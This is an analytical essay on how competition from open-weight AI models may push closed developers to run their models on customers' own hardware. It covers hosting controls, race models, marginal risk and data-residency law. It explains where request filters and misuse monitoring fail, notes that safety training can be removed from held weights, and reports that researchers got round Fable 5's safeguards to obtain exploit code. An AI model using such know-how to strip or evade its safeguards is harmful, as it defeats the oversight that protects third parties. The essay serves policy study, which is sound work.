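# Competition from open-weight AI models and the move of closed models onto customers' own hardware

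## Closed access, open weights and the forms of on-premises deployment

A trained AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called the model weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model gives useful output. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights and enough computing power can then run the model on new input, which is called inference. They can also change the weights, for instance by training the model a little further on examples they choose, which is called fine-tuning. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, points out that a file of weights is therefore both information that people can copy and pass on and a tool that does work. A company that wants to sell the work without giving away the file has to let customers use the model without letting them copy the weights.

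Under closed access, customers use a model without ever holding a usable copy of its weights. The most common form is hosted access, in which the model runs on servers belonging to the developer or its cloud partner. Customers usually reach it through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another and receive answers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, though its licence may forbid some uses and the developer may keep the training data and code private. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) reserves the term "fully open" for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights.

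Hosted access sends the customer's data to somebody else's machines, which a hospital, bank or defence ministry may be unable or unwilling to allow. On-premises deployment instead runs the model on machines in the customer's own facilities. Some of these installations are air-gapped, meaning they have no outside network connection, even to the vendor. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists local use among the properties that distinguish open models from closed ones. Two developments have since made that distinction less clear. OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and vendors began offering closed models on customers' premises. Google's Gemini became available this way in 2025, and Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's models followed in December 2026 through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business (Amazon,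 *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership*, 2026; Business Quarter, *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities*, 2026).

### The powers of a host

Hosting a model gives its developer four kinds of control. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers. It can filter each request by checking the prompt before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the customer. It can also record prompts and answers to monitor use across requests, and it can change or withdraw the model.

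The other three depend on the developer keeping the weights. Shevlane separates controls on how people use a model from controls on modifying and reproducing it, and argues that a developer needs both, because a user who can retrain the model can remove the limits on its use. Releasing the weights but withholding a smaller component does not help much. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users who found substitute code online could run the full model, and the rest could not use it at all. Keeping the weights does not give a developer complete control either. Customers can train a new model on the answers of a hosted one, although quotas can slow this down. And where a closed developer sells fine-tuning as a service, Kapoor and colleagues note, customers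 may be able to weaken the model's safety training much as holders of open weights can.

A filter is usually a separate program, often a smaller model, that classifies prompts or answers and blocks the forbidden kinds. It runs on the server and is not part of the model's weights, so someone who runs only the model has no filter unless they install one. Models can also be trained to refuse requests themselves. Those refusals are part of the weights, although anyone who has the weights can often train them out.

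Misuse monitoring means analysing many requests together for harm that no single request reveals. For example, one request to polish an email to a bank's customers looks like ordinary office work, but several thousand from one account, each in the name of a different bank, suggest phishing. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) said that it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks. OpenAI argued that it could not have done this if the hackers had run the models on their own hardware. This is hard to dispute, although OpenAI did not estimate the harm it had prevented, and state-backed hackers could presumably turn to other tools. Monitoring also helps developers correct their guesses about misuse. Two years into running its API, OpenAI wrote that misuse had often taken different forms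 from the ones it had feared most.

Finally, a host can retrain the model, tighten the rules, close one account or switch the model off for everybody. A developer that has published weights can stop downloads from the official channels, but it cannot recall existing copies, which users can share with each other.

Customers do not always welcome this power. Kapoor and colleagues complain that closed developers have made research harder to reproduce by retiring models. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum about running models on one's own machine, and found that some members regard hosted models as opaque and unstable. Some of these members want copies that nobody can revoke and safeguards that they can remove, both of which writers on AI risk list as dangers.

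### Forms of deployment

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to a model, rather than just open and closed: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. There is no level between API and downloadable, so two current ways of running a closed model on a customer's premises have no obvious place on the list. In managed on-premises deployment, the model runs at the customer's site on equipment that a vendor supplies, locks or operates, which is meant to prevent the customer from copying the weights. With licensed weights, the developer gives the weights to a paying customer under contract, and the customer runs the model itself.

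The table below sets out what each arrangement leaves a developer able to do, which is not always what the developer does.

| Form of deployment | Who holds the weights | Filters on each request | Monitoring across requests | Change and withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | The developer | The developer runs them | Full, unless the developer has agreed to keep no records | At any time |
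| Partner cloud | The cloud company, by agreement with the developer | Possible, on the cloud company's servers | Mostly up to the cloud company; the developer may have no access to content | Through the cloud company |
| Managed on-premises, connected | The customer's site houses them, on equipment meant to prevent copying | Can come with the vendor's software | Prompts and answers can stay on site, out of the developer's view | Survives while the machine depends on a link to the vendor |
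| Managed on-premises, air-gapped | The customer's site houses them, on equipment meant to prevent copying | Can come with the software, but the vendor cannot check on them from outside | None by the developer | Needs the customer's cooperation, or an expiry date built in beforehand |
| Licensed weights | The customer, under contract | The customer decides, within the contract | None directly | Contract terms, perhaps a licence key that expires |
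| Open weights | Anyone who downloads them | Each user decides | None by default; some hosting companies could help | Future downloads only |

A developer can lose the ability to monitor how its model is used even while the weights remain in the cloud. Amazon's Bedrock service gives customers access to models from Anthropic and others, and Amazon states that model providers have no access to customer content. Any search for misuse in that content then falls to Amazon. Even on a developer's own API, a customer may obtain zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no copy of prompts and outputs after answering. Filters can still work in that case because they act while the request is passing through, but far less data remains to compare afterwards.

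"On-premises" can describe any of the last four rows, which differ greatly. Suppose two banks each tell their regulator that they run a language model on-premises. The first has bought the connected version of Gemini and runs it on a machine in its own server room. The machine uses confidential computing, which keeps data and code encrypted or isolated in use, even from the machine's operator. It must also stay in constant contact with Google over the internet for attestation, in which the hardware supplies signed proof of the software it is running. Google Cloud warns that if contact is lost for more than 30 minutes, the model shuts down until contact resumes. The bank's data stay on its local network, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, but Google supplies and manages the software and could presumably stop the model by declining the attestation. The second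 bank has downloaded an open-weight model, so nobody outside the bank can switch it off or learn what the staff do with it.

An air-gapped installation falls somewhere between the arrangements at these two banks. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes a version that needs no connection to Google Cloud, so someone brings in the software on a portable drive. The equipment may protect the weights as well as before, but a developer who discovers a dangerous flaw in the model can no longer fix it remotely and has to ask the customer to install the new version.

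Filters can also be included in on-premises deployments, though the customer may then control them. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google's on-premises release came with audit logs and built-in tools that let enterprises detect harmful content and enforce their policies. These tools suit an employer worried about misuse by its staff, but they do much less against misuse by the customer itself, because the customer would be reading its own logs.

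A developer that licenses its weights can control their use only through the contract and whatever restrictions it has built into the software. Shevlane suggests choosing recipients carefully and issuing licence keys that expire, but judges these methods likely to be less secure than their cloud equivalents and sees no way for the developer to monitor use directly. The contract still offers some protection, because the company that signed it can be identified and located and has a reputation to lose. Kapoor and colleagues consider the terms on an open download, by contrast, hard to enforce and easy for malicious actors to ignore. Restrictions on who may receive weights can also fail. Kapoor and colleagues cite LLaMA 1, which Meta released in March 2023 with limits on who could use it, as a demonstration that such weights may in effect become public.

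### The early safety case for closed access

OpenAI argued for withholding weights on grounds of safety before it had a product to sell. In *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019), it announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (roughly, weights) that had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It published only a much smaller version. OpenAI feared that others might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate people online or automate spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to gain time for a discussion.

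In May 2019 OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing a family of models gradually to allow time to study the effects of each stage. It released a version with 345 million parameters to the public and shared the two larger ones only with partners in AI and security. One reason OpenAI gave for publishing the 345-million version was that many others could already train something similar, so even in this first case rivals' abilities influenced its decision about what was safe to release.

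OpenAI released the full weights of GPT-2 nine months after first announcing the model. Other groups had released larger language models by then, so withholding GPT-2 probably protected little. OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, but conceded that it could not be aware of all threats. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that misuse was possible by fine-tuning GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies. It is therefore hard to judge from the outcome whether the caution was worthwhile. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, had left open whether withholding the model was correct, but criticised how OpenAI did it and warned of the risks of hinting at dangers without backing them up.

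In 2020, OpenAI gave up staged release and sold access to GPT-3 through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations apart from big companies could have used the weights. And an API made it easier to respond to misuse, because the company could widen access over time and cut it off where harm appeared, whereas it could not adjust access to a published model. OpenAI reviewed each application before it went live, and said it would end access for uses such as harassment, spam and radicalization.

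All three reasons favored hosting, which brought in money and preserved all four powers, so an outsider could not tell how much the safety reason mattered by itself. It was also unclear how much the powers improved safety. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues called for evidence of marginal risk, the harm that open models add beyond what people could already do with closed models or a web search. They found existing research insufficient to determine this risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons. Closed access also concentrates decisions about acceptable use in a few companies. Shevlane accepts that this is a problem and replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, but this assumes a host able to enforce them.

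A bank that wants a model in its own building, and cannot get a closed one there on terms it likes, can download an open-weight model instead, so a closed developer may lose a customer over each power it insists on keeping. UA.News' *AWS cloud service to allow running Claude model in data centers* cites TechCrunch's view that the AWS offer of on-site Claude could reach organisations that have been turning to open-weight models on their own hardware. Such competition might remove a host's powers one by one, whatever developers intend for safety, perhaps starting with monitoring, then the ability to withdraw a model, and finally custody of the weights. It might also stop well short of that, if locked equipment can keep weights secret in a customer's building or if developers are willing to lose the sale.

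## The argument that competition overrides safety intentions

The case for expecting competition to wear away closed access starts from four premises:

1. Some organisations will use a model only on hardware they control.
2. Open-weight models can do the work that many of these organisations need.
3. A closed developer that refuses to put its model on their premises therefore loses their business.
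4. At least one of its rivals will not refuse.

The conclusion is that every closed developer eventually gives way, whatever it would prefer. As it stands, this does not follow. A developer could accept all four premises and decide to live with the loss. The argument needs a fifth:

5. For each closed developer, refusing costs more in profit than giving way would cost it in harm to itself.

Even with this addition, the argument does not show that erosion would be steady. A developer under pressure has reason to give up only what it must to keep the customer, so erosion continues only if buyers keep asking for more concessions or rivals keep offering them.

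### When giving way pays

Let π be the extra profit a developer expects from offering on-premises deployment rather than refusing, after paying for secure equipment. Let H be the expected harm to everyone, for example from misuse that nobody can monitor or from thieves who copy the weights at a customer's site. Let s be the fraction of H that falls on the developer itself, through lawsuits, fines and lost reputation. A developer that cares only about profit makes the offer when

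π > sH.

Since s is normally less than one, there is a range, sH < π < H, in which the developer goes ahead although the expected harm is greater than its profit. (A full accounting would add the benefit to customers, which could be large.) A developer that cares about safety for its own sake acts as if s were higher, but in this model its good intentions change the outcome only if they raise sH above π.

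There are reasons to expect a low s. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written by three researchers then at OpenAI, points out that AI accidents and misuse often hurt people who are not customers, that it may be hard to hold any one company liable for diffuse harm, and that a very large harm could exceed what a company or its insurer can pay. The paper also stresses that treating companies as pure profit-seekers is an implausible worst case.

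The size of π depends on what rivals do. Suppose there are two closed developers, A and B, with the following invented figures, in millions of dollars a year.

- Organisations that insist on their own hardware are worth 40 in profit before security costs. They all go to a developer that offers alone, or split evenly between two.
- Locked equipment and its upkeep cost each developer that offers 30.
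- Each developer's offer causes expected harm of 75, of which the developer bears 15.
- Some customers want a single supplier for sensitive and ordinary work. If only one developer offers, they move hosted business worth 40 to it from the other.

If both developers refuse, organisations that insist on their own hardware keep using open-weight models, and neither gains or loses compared with today.

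| | B refuses | B offers |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | A 0, B 0 | A −40, B 35 |
| **A offers** | A 35, B −40 | A −25, B −25 |

If B refuses, A earns 40 + 40 − 30 − 15 = 35 by offering and 0 by refusing. If B offers, A loses 25 by offering too (20 − 30 − 15) and 40 by refusing. A therefore does better by offering in both cases, and so does B. Both offer and each loses 25, when both could have stayed at 0 by refusing. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Rivalry between the closed developers causes this result. A developer with no closed rival would refuse, because by offering it would earn 40, pay 30 and bear 15, for an overall loss of 5.

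The next table changes one number at a time and shows A's amounts. B's are the same with the roles reversed, and both developers still get 0 if both refuse.

| Number changed | A offers alone | A refuses alone | Both offer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | −40 | −25 | Both offer |
| Harm the developer bears, from 15 to 35 | 15 | −40 | −45 | One offers |
| Harm the developer bears, from 15 to 60 | −10 | −40 | −70 | Neither offers |
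| Security cost, from 30 to 50 | 15 | −40 | −45 | One offers |
| Security cost, from 30 to 3 | 62 | −40 | 2 | Both offer and both gain |
| Profit from on-site customers, from 40 to 4 | −1 | −40 | −43 | Neither offers |
| Hosted business that moves, from 40 to 4 | −1 | −4 | −25 | Neither offers |

Moderate liability leaves one developer in the market, because the second would lose more by entering than by staying out. Only heavy liability keeps both out. Expensive security has a similar effect. Very cheap security also ends the dilemma, but by making entry profitable for both developers, so neither has reason to regret it, though third parties may still suffer the harm.

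Profit from on-site customers might fall like this if the free alternative improved, since few buyers would pay much for a closed model when an open-weight one is nearly as good. On these numbers neither developer offers on-site deployment, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts. But a better open-weight model might also win ordinary hosted work from a developer that refuses to offer it. Suppose each developer that refuses loses 20 this way. Each then loses 20 in total if both refuse, 1 if it alone offers, 60 if it alone refuses and 43 if both offer, so both offer again. Whether open-weight competition pushes closed developers to offer on-site deployment therefore depends largely on how much other business they would lose along with the on-site customers.

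Askell and colleagues note that such problems are easier to solve when the same players meet repeatedly. Suppose A and B face the first table every year, and each withholds the product until the other offers it, then offers it every year after that. A developer that offers first gains 35 once but loses 25 in every later year. Withholding is therefore more profitable for any developer that values next year's profit at more than about 58% of this year's, as most companies presumably do. Each side would also notice a breach quickly, because it is hard to sell a product to banks and ministries in secret. But the tacit deal becomes fragile with five or six developers, and an explicit agreement to withhold a product might attract antitrust scrutiny.

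### What the race literature adds

Most formal work on competition and AI safety deals with the speed of development rather than the terms of sale. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability one minus its safety level. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity.

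When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.2 means a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.6 lowers the chance to 40%. Halving the enmity lowers the 80% chance to 60%. Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams usually raise the danger, and that the danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own.

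This supports the idea that a developer with a rival close behind has little room for caution, but it fits on-premises sales only loosely. The teams decide once and compete for a single prize, while a developer sells to many customers year after year and can change its terms. Refusing an on-site sale reduces a developer's revenue, which slows its research only indirectly.

Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies, which also gain from being early, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers make those firms pay for their failures, which means that s, as defined above, is higher. They list five things that make cooperation more likely: trust that others will cooperate, large gains from joint cooperation, small losses for a company that cooperates alone, small gains from cheating, and large losses when everyone cheats. Trust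 alone is not enough in the first table, where offering has the higher payoff even for a developer that is certain its rival will refuse, so one of the payoffs has to change as well.

Newer models allow firms to respond to each other over time. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each advance their technology until they stop permanently, under a shared risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When this risk is high compared with the gains from continuing, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each sees immediately that the other has stopped, the race ends at a definite point. If they find out too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at its own pace. Low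 risk leads only to racing, intermediate risk permits either racing or restraint, and high risk rules out the equilibrium in which both always race. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress.

In both of these models, firms hold back because the disaster would ruin them too. Most of the harm from a customer's misuse of an on-site model would fall on people other than the developer, so the developer would be closer to the low-risk case, in which firms race. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find restraint easier if they took social losses into account. However, rivals can see when a developer announces an on-premises product, and this observability favors restraint.

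According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) showed that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, better-paid but riskier kind. The results and a model fitted to them suggest that fear of falling behind and the opponent's behaviour can lead to unsafe choices that attitudes to risk alone do not explain. Participants in an experiment are a weak guide to how the board of a large company would behave, but the finding does suggest that real developers might compromise on safety even when the payoffs do not require it.

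Not everyone accepts that the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that enthusiasts for a race to build AI of general human ability overestimate its rewards and overlook how much racing provokes opponents to race too. The invented numbers used here are open to the same doubt, because the dilemma disappears if on-site business is small or hosted customers don't switch.

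### Openness as a competitive choice

Economists who study why companies publish weights mostly treat it as a business strategy. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) describes open release as a way to cut costs or enter price-sensitive markets. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) weighs the immediate revenue from an API against the improvements that outside developers contribute to an open model. It finds that for-profit organisations are 14–18% less likely than others to open a model, but that large technology companies are 20% more likely to do so than other for-profit firms, other things being equal. Open-weight models can come from companies that earn their money elsewhere and face little of the competitive pressure that a specialist model seller would.

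Competition can also make a developer less open. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse a market with an established developer, a customer that builds a product on the developer's model, and a rival developer that arrives later. Openness, which here includes documentation and tools as well as weights, makes the model cheaper to adapt but makes it easier for the customer to switch to the rival. Experience with the first model gives the customer a reason to stay. When experience matters little, the developer opens fully and charges a high fee before the customer leaves. When it matters more, the developer restricts openness to keep the customer. When it matters a great deal, the developer cuts its fee and partly opens up again.

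If Xu and colleagues are right, competition does not push in a single direction. They cite Meta, which published its Llama weights through 2025 but released Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable weights. Their account of lock-in is also relevant to the last row of the second table, because a customer whose staff have spent two years learning one hosted model may keep it for ordinary work and run a different one on-site.

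### Whether a near-equal open model makes the concession harmless

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. When this capability lag is short, a dissatisfied customer can easily switch to an open-weight model, which puts more pressure on a closed developer to install its model on the customer's hardware. But installing it then adds little harm, because even a customer with bad intentions already has access to a model that is almost as good. When the lag is long, an on-site closed model is more dangerous, but the developer can more easily refuse to install it because the customer has no good substitute. If this is correct, competition forces developers to install models on customers' hardware mainly when doing so adds little harm.

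This is a good reply to the argument, and it seems right for a bank that wants to summarise contracts. It applies Kapoor and colleagues' test of marginal risk, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts the same reasoning for models that only replicate cheap and accessible capabilities. OpenAI used similar reasoning before releasing gpt-oss. Its paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compared the model with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all open-weight, and gave the difference in harm more weight than in earlier releases because nobody can intervene much after publication.

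Developers have also written the idea into their safety policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that six companies' frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but the company added a broader clause in October 2024. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, promising to remain more protective than the competing developer and to acknowledge any change publicly. Google DeepMind added a sentence in February 2025 that made its adoption of safety protocols partly dependent on whether others adopted them, but removed it that September. These clauses show that companies have prepared for the situation the argument describes, but not that any company has used one.

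One weakness of the reply is that it assumes the pressure comes from open-weight models. In the first table above, A gives way because B, another closed developer, would otherwise take its hosted customers. This could happen even if open-weight models were years behind, and A and B might then install their newest models at hundreds of sites while the added harm was still large.

Theft makes this worse, because even a trustworthy customer may have an intruder in its server room. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that stolen closed weights would carry much the same risks as open ones, possibly with none of the mitigations, and that there was no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025. A thief who took a frontier model would not have to wait for open-weight models to catch up. If the thief then published it, the lag would fall to zero, and almost any later on-site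 sale of a similar model would pass a test based on added harm.

Open models that trail closed ones by a short time on average may also trail by much longer in a particular skill. A closed model might be only slightly better than its open rival at office work, which is what the customer pays for, but far better at finding software vulnerabilities. Williams and colleagues add that two models with different strengths may do more harm together than either could alone, and that some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of users regardless of what else is available. They also doubt that companies can judge a rival's capabilities and safeguards accurately enough to rely on the comparison.

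A new model's measured risk also depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) describes two baselines, a world without modern AI and the riskiest models already available. Under the second, each release can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. For example, ten successive releases that each raise the risk by 5% raise it by 63% in total. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that this increase may go undetected, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes such clauses for tying standards to industry practice rather than to an absolute level of risk.

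An exchange on the forum LessWrong shows why the two sides can misunderstand each other. The post *marginal risk is bs* argues that with only three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be at least a tenth of the total. A commenter disputed this with an example of three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one of them does so is 99.2%, and removing one developer lowers it only to 96%. The arithmetic is right, but each of the three could truthfully say that it adds only about three percentage points, and all three could go ahead on that basis, leaving the total risk at 99.2%.

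### Predictions that evidence could contradict

If the first premise is right and some organisations really insist on their own hardware, they should keep refusing hosted access even when a developer offers zero data retention or servers in their own country. If most of them accept once the terms improve, their insistence was more a bargaining position than a requirement. If the second premise is right, these organisations should be using open-weight models for real work, not only in trials. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites a finding that the open and closed shares of one online marketplace moved with relative price and capability, which suggests that many buyers treat the two as substitutes. But customers of an online marketplace are already willing to use hosted models, so the finding is weak evidence about a ministry that is not.

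According to the third premise, a developer without an on-premises product should lose contracts to competitors that have one, or to open-weight models. If a developer refused to offer one and its sales to banks, hospitals and governments still grew strongly, that would be evidence against the premise. The fourth premise would be doubtful if the leading closed developers all held back from offering on-premises products for years, with or without an agreement.

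The fifth premise is harder to test because a developer may offer on-site models simply for the profit. Timing helps a little. If competition is responsible, offers should follow soon after a rival's offer or a strong open-weight release, and they should come even from developers that had refused for safety reasons. The clearest counterexample would be a developer that kept its most capable models off customers' premises while visibly losing business over it. If the stronger claim of steady erosion is right, the terms should also loosen from one contract to the next. If they stop loosening while still requiring locked equipment, customers have got what they wanted and the pressure has stopped.

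## Why organisations want models on their own hardware, and how many do

The argument that competition erodes closed access starts from the premise that some organisations will use a model only on hardware they control. The reasons buyers and vendors give include laws on where data is kept, lawsuits, trade secrets, the risk of losing access, and cost. But a customer can often get much of what it wants without a machine in its own building. A bank that only needs its data to stay in the country, for example, might accept a rented server there and not press a closed developer for anything more.

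### Laws on where data are and who can demand them

Akbank, one of Turkey's largest private banks, is considering running Claude on AWS equipment in its own data centre. Its executive vice president, Gökhan Gökçay, explained in Clubic's *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (2026) that Turkish banks face strict local rules on where they must keep their systems and data. He saw the AWS offer as a chance to build the "sovereign infrastructure" the bank needs.

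The main rule is a regulation that Turkey's banking regulator published in March 2020. According to Esin Attorney Partnership's *New Regulation On Bank IT Systems And Electronic Banking Services* (2020), banks must keep their primary and secondary systems (roughly, the systems that carry out banking and their backups) in Turkey. They may use a cloud provider, but its machines must be in Turkey and reserved for a single bank. If the regulator approves, several institutions under its supervision can share machines, as long as each bank has its own portion. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, still lists the duty to keep such cloud systems in the country.

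Banks in Turkey cannot send confidential customer information to third parties abroad unless the customer specifically asks them to, according to IAPP's *Turkey's new data storage and transfer requirements for banks*. The few exceptions include audits and court requests. Complying with the country's general privacy law is not enough, and individuals who break the rule can face up to three years in prison.

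Zero data retention would probably not make it legal for a loan officer to paste a customer's accounts into a hosted model that runs in Virginia, because the rule concerns sending the information abroad, whether or not anyone keeps it. A server in Istanbul would solve that problem, even in another company's building. Daily Sabah's *Big Tech bets on Türkiye as cloud investments accelerate* describes an AWS site in Istanbul that lets organisations keep their work physically in Turkey, and a cloud region that Google plans there. However, an ordinary shared cloud might still break the rule on reserved machines. The law therefore seems to require Akbank to use machines in Turkey that it does not share with the general public. AWS equipment in Akbank's own data centre would meet that requirement, but so might a reserved server at a Turkish hosting company, within the limits on what an outside supplier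 may see.

Professional secrecy can create a similar demand. Forlex, a Brazilian legal software company, says on AWS's product page that many Brazilian law firms need sensitive client data to stay in their own data centres. Forlex wants to sell to these firms and AWS wants to sell to Forlex, so its statement is weaker evidence than a rule or a signed contract.

A foreign court may still be able to obtain data kept in the country. In 2018 the US Congress passed the CLOUD Act. It added *18 U.S.C. § 2713*, which requires a provider to disclose customer data in its "possession, custody, or control" whether the data are inside or outside the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* explains that the Act settled a dispute over data held abroad, which the Supreme Court had been about to decide in a case against Microsoft. Choosing a European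 provider does not always avoid the disclosure requirement. If the provider has a US subsidiary, American authorities can serve an order on the subsidiary, and the order can cover data at the foreign parent if the subsidiary controls them (Global Data Review, 2019).

These warrants require probable cause that the communications contain evidence of a crime, so a hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' notes probably faces little risk from them. A foreign defence ministry may still object to the possibility that an American court could order a provider to hand over its communications. It can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own machines, because no provider is then involved.

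Akbank's legal position would be less clear if it had AWS equipment in its building. *Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control' for Privacy Issues* (2019) notes that the Act never defines its central phrase. AWS states that it designed its hardware so that nobody, including AWS, can access a customer's sensitive work. If this is true, AWS could argue that it does not control the data. A prosecutor could reply that AWS operates the machines and updates their firmware. The AWS offer might therefore satisfy the Turkish rule on location but still leave the data at some risk from an American warrant.

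### Records in somebody else's lawsuit

A customer's records can also become evidence in a lawsuit that doesn't involve the customer. News organisations that are suing OpenAI over copyright asked for ChatGPT conversations as evidence. On 5 January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld a magistrate judge's order that OpenAI hand over 20 million anonymised conversations (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026). OpenAI had itself proposed handing over 20 million, but then wanted to search them and provide only those that involved the plaintiffs' works (Lee, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, 2026). The court required all of them, partly because the other conversations could be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying.

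Most of the people in those conversations presumably had no connection with the case. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards that satisfied the magistrate judge: cutting the number of conversations from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and restricting by order how the parties may use the evidence. These safeguards may be enough for someone who asked for a recipe, but removing names helps less with business documents. A memo about merging a country's second- and third-largest supermarket chains identifies both companies even without their names.

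An organisation that runs its own model leaves no conversations with a provider. A court could still demand the organisation's own logs, but it would know about the demand and could contest it. Zero data retention offers much of the same protection without requiring the organisation to run its own server, as long as the developer keeps its promise and no court orders it to start saving records. The order is therefore a stronger reason to keep fewer records than to buy hardware.

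### Paying twice for a model

On 12 July 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, published an essay on X called "The Reverse Information Paradox". PPC Land's *Nadella says using AI models forces firms to leak their own know-how* (2026) traces the title to a 1962 paper by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow's paradox, as Raj (2026) summarises it in *Satya Nadella coins 'Reverse Information Paradox', flags AI risks*, is that buyers of information cannot know what it is worth until they have seen it, but by then they have it without paying. Nadella argued that AI puts the buyer in the weak position instead, because a company has to pay for a model and also reveal what it knows to get good work out of it.

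*Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an explanation that models learn from "exhaust", meaning the prompts people write, the tools that AI agents use and the corrections people make. For example, a chip designer's engineers might use a model to check circuit layouts. Each time the model suggests something that would overheat, an engineer explains the problem. A single explanation reveals little, but after two years the conversations might amount to a manual of the company's design rules. If the model's developer trained its next model on those conversations, the chip designer's competitors could benefit.

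For this to happen, the developer must train on its customers' data or study them in some other way. Contracts can forbid this, and Clubic reports that neither AWS nor Anthropic will train on what customers do with Claude in their own data centres. But customers may be unable to check whether a developer keeps such a promise on a hosted service, and a company whose value lies mostly in trade secrets may not want to depend on it. DonanımHaber's *Şirketler artık yapay zeka modellerini kendi veri merkezlerinde çalıştırabilecek* (2026) reports that Anthropic's examples of who might want Claude on-site included chipmakers, for their intellectual property, and financial firms, for their trading strategies.

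Nadella recommended private learning environments in the cloud, rather than models in companies' own buildings, with software that lets a company switch between AI providers. Nolan points out that Microsoft sells this. She makes a similar point about Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, who said business customers were privately "livid" with their AI vendors. Both men know many large customers, so the complaint is probably genuine, but neither is a neutral source on how common it is.

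### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to US export controls. The government applied them to Fable 5 and to Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The controls barred access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

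The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counts this as a 19-day suspension. The restored service has a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. A company that had built a product on Fable 5 in its first three days would have had to switch models in June and test its product again in July.

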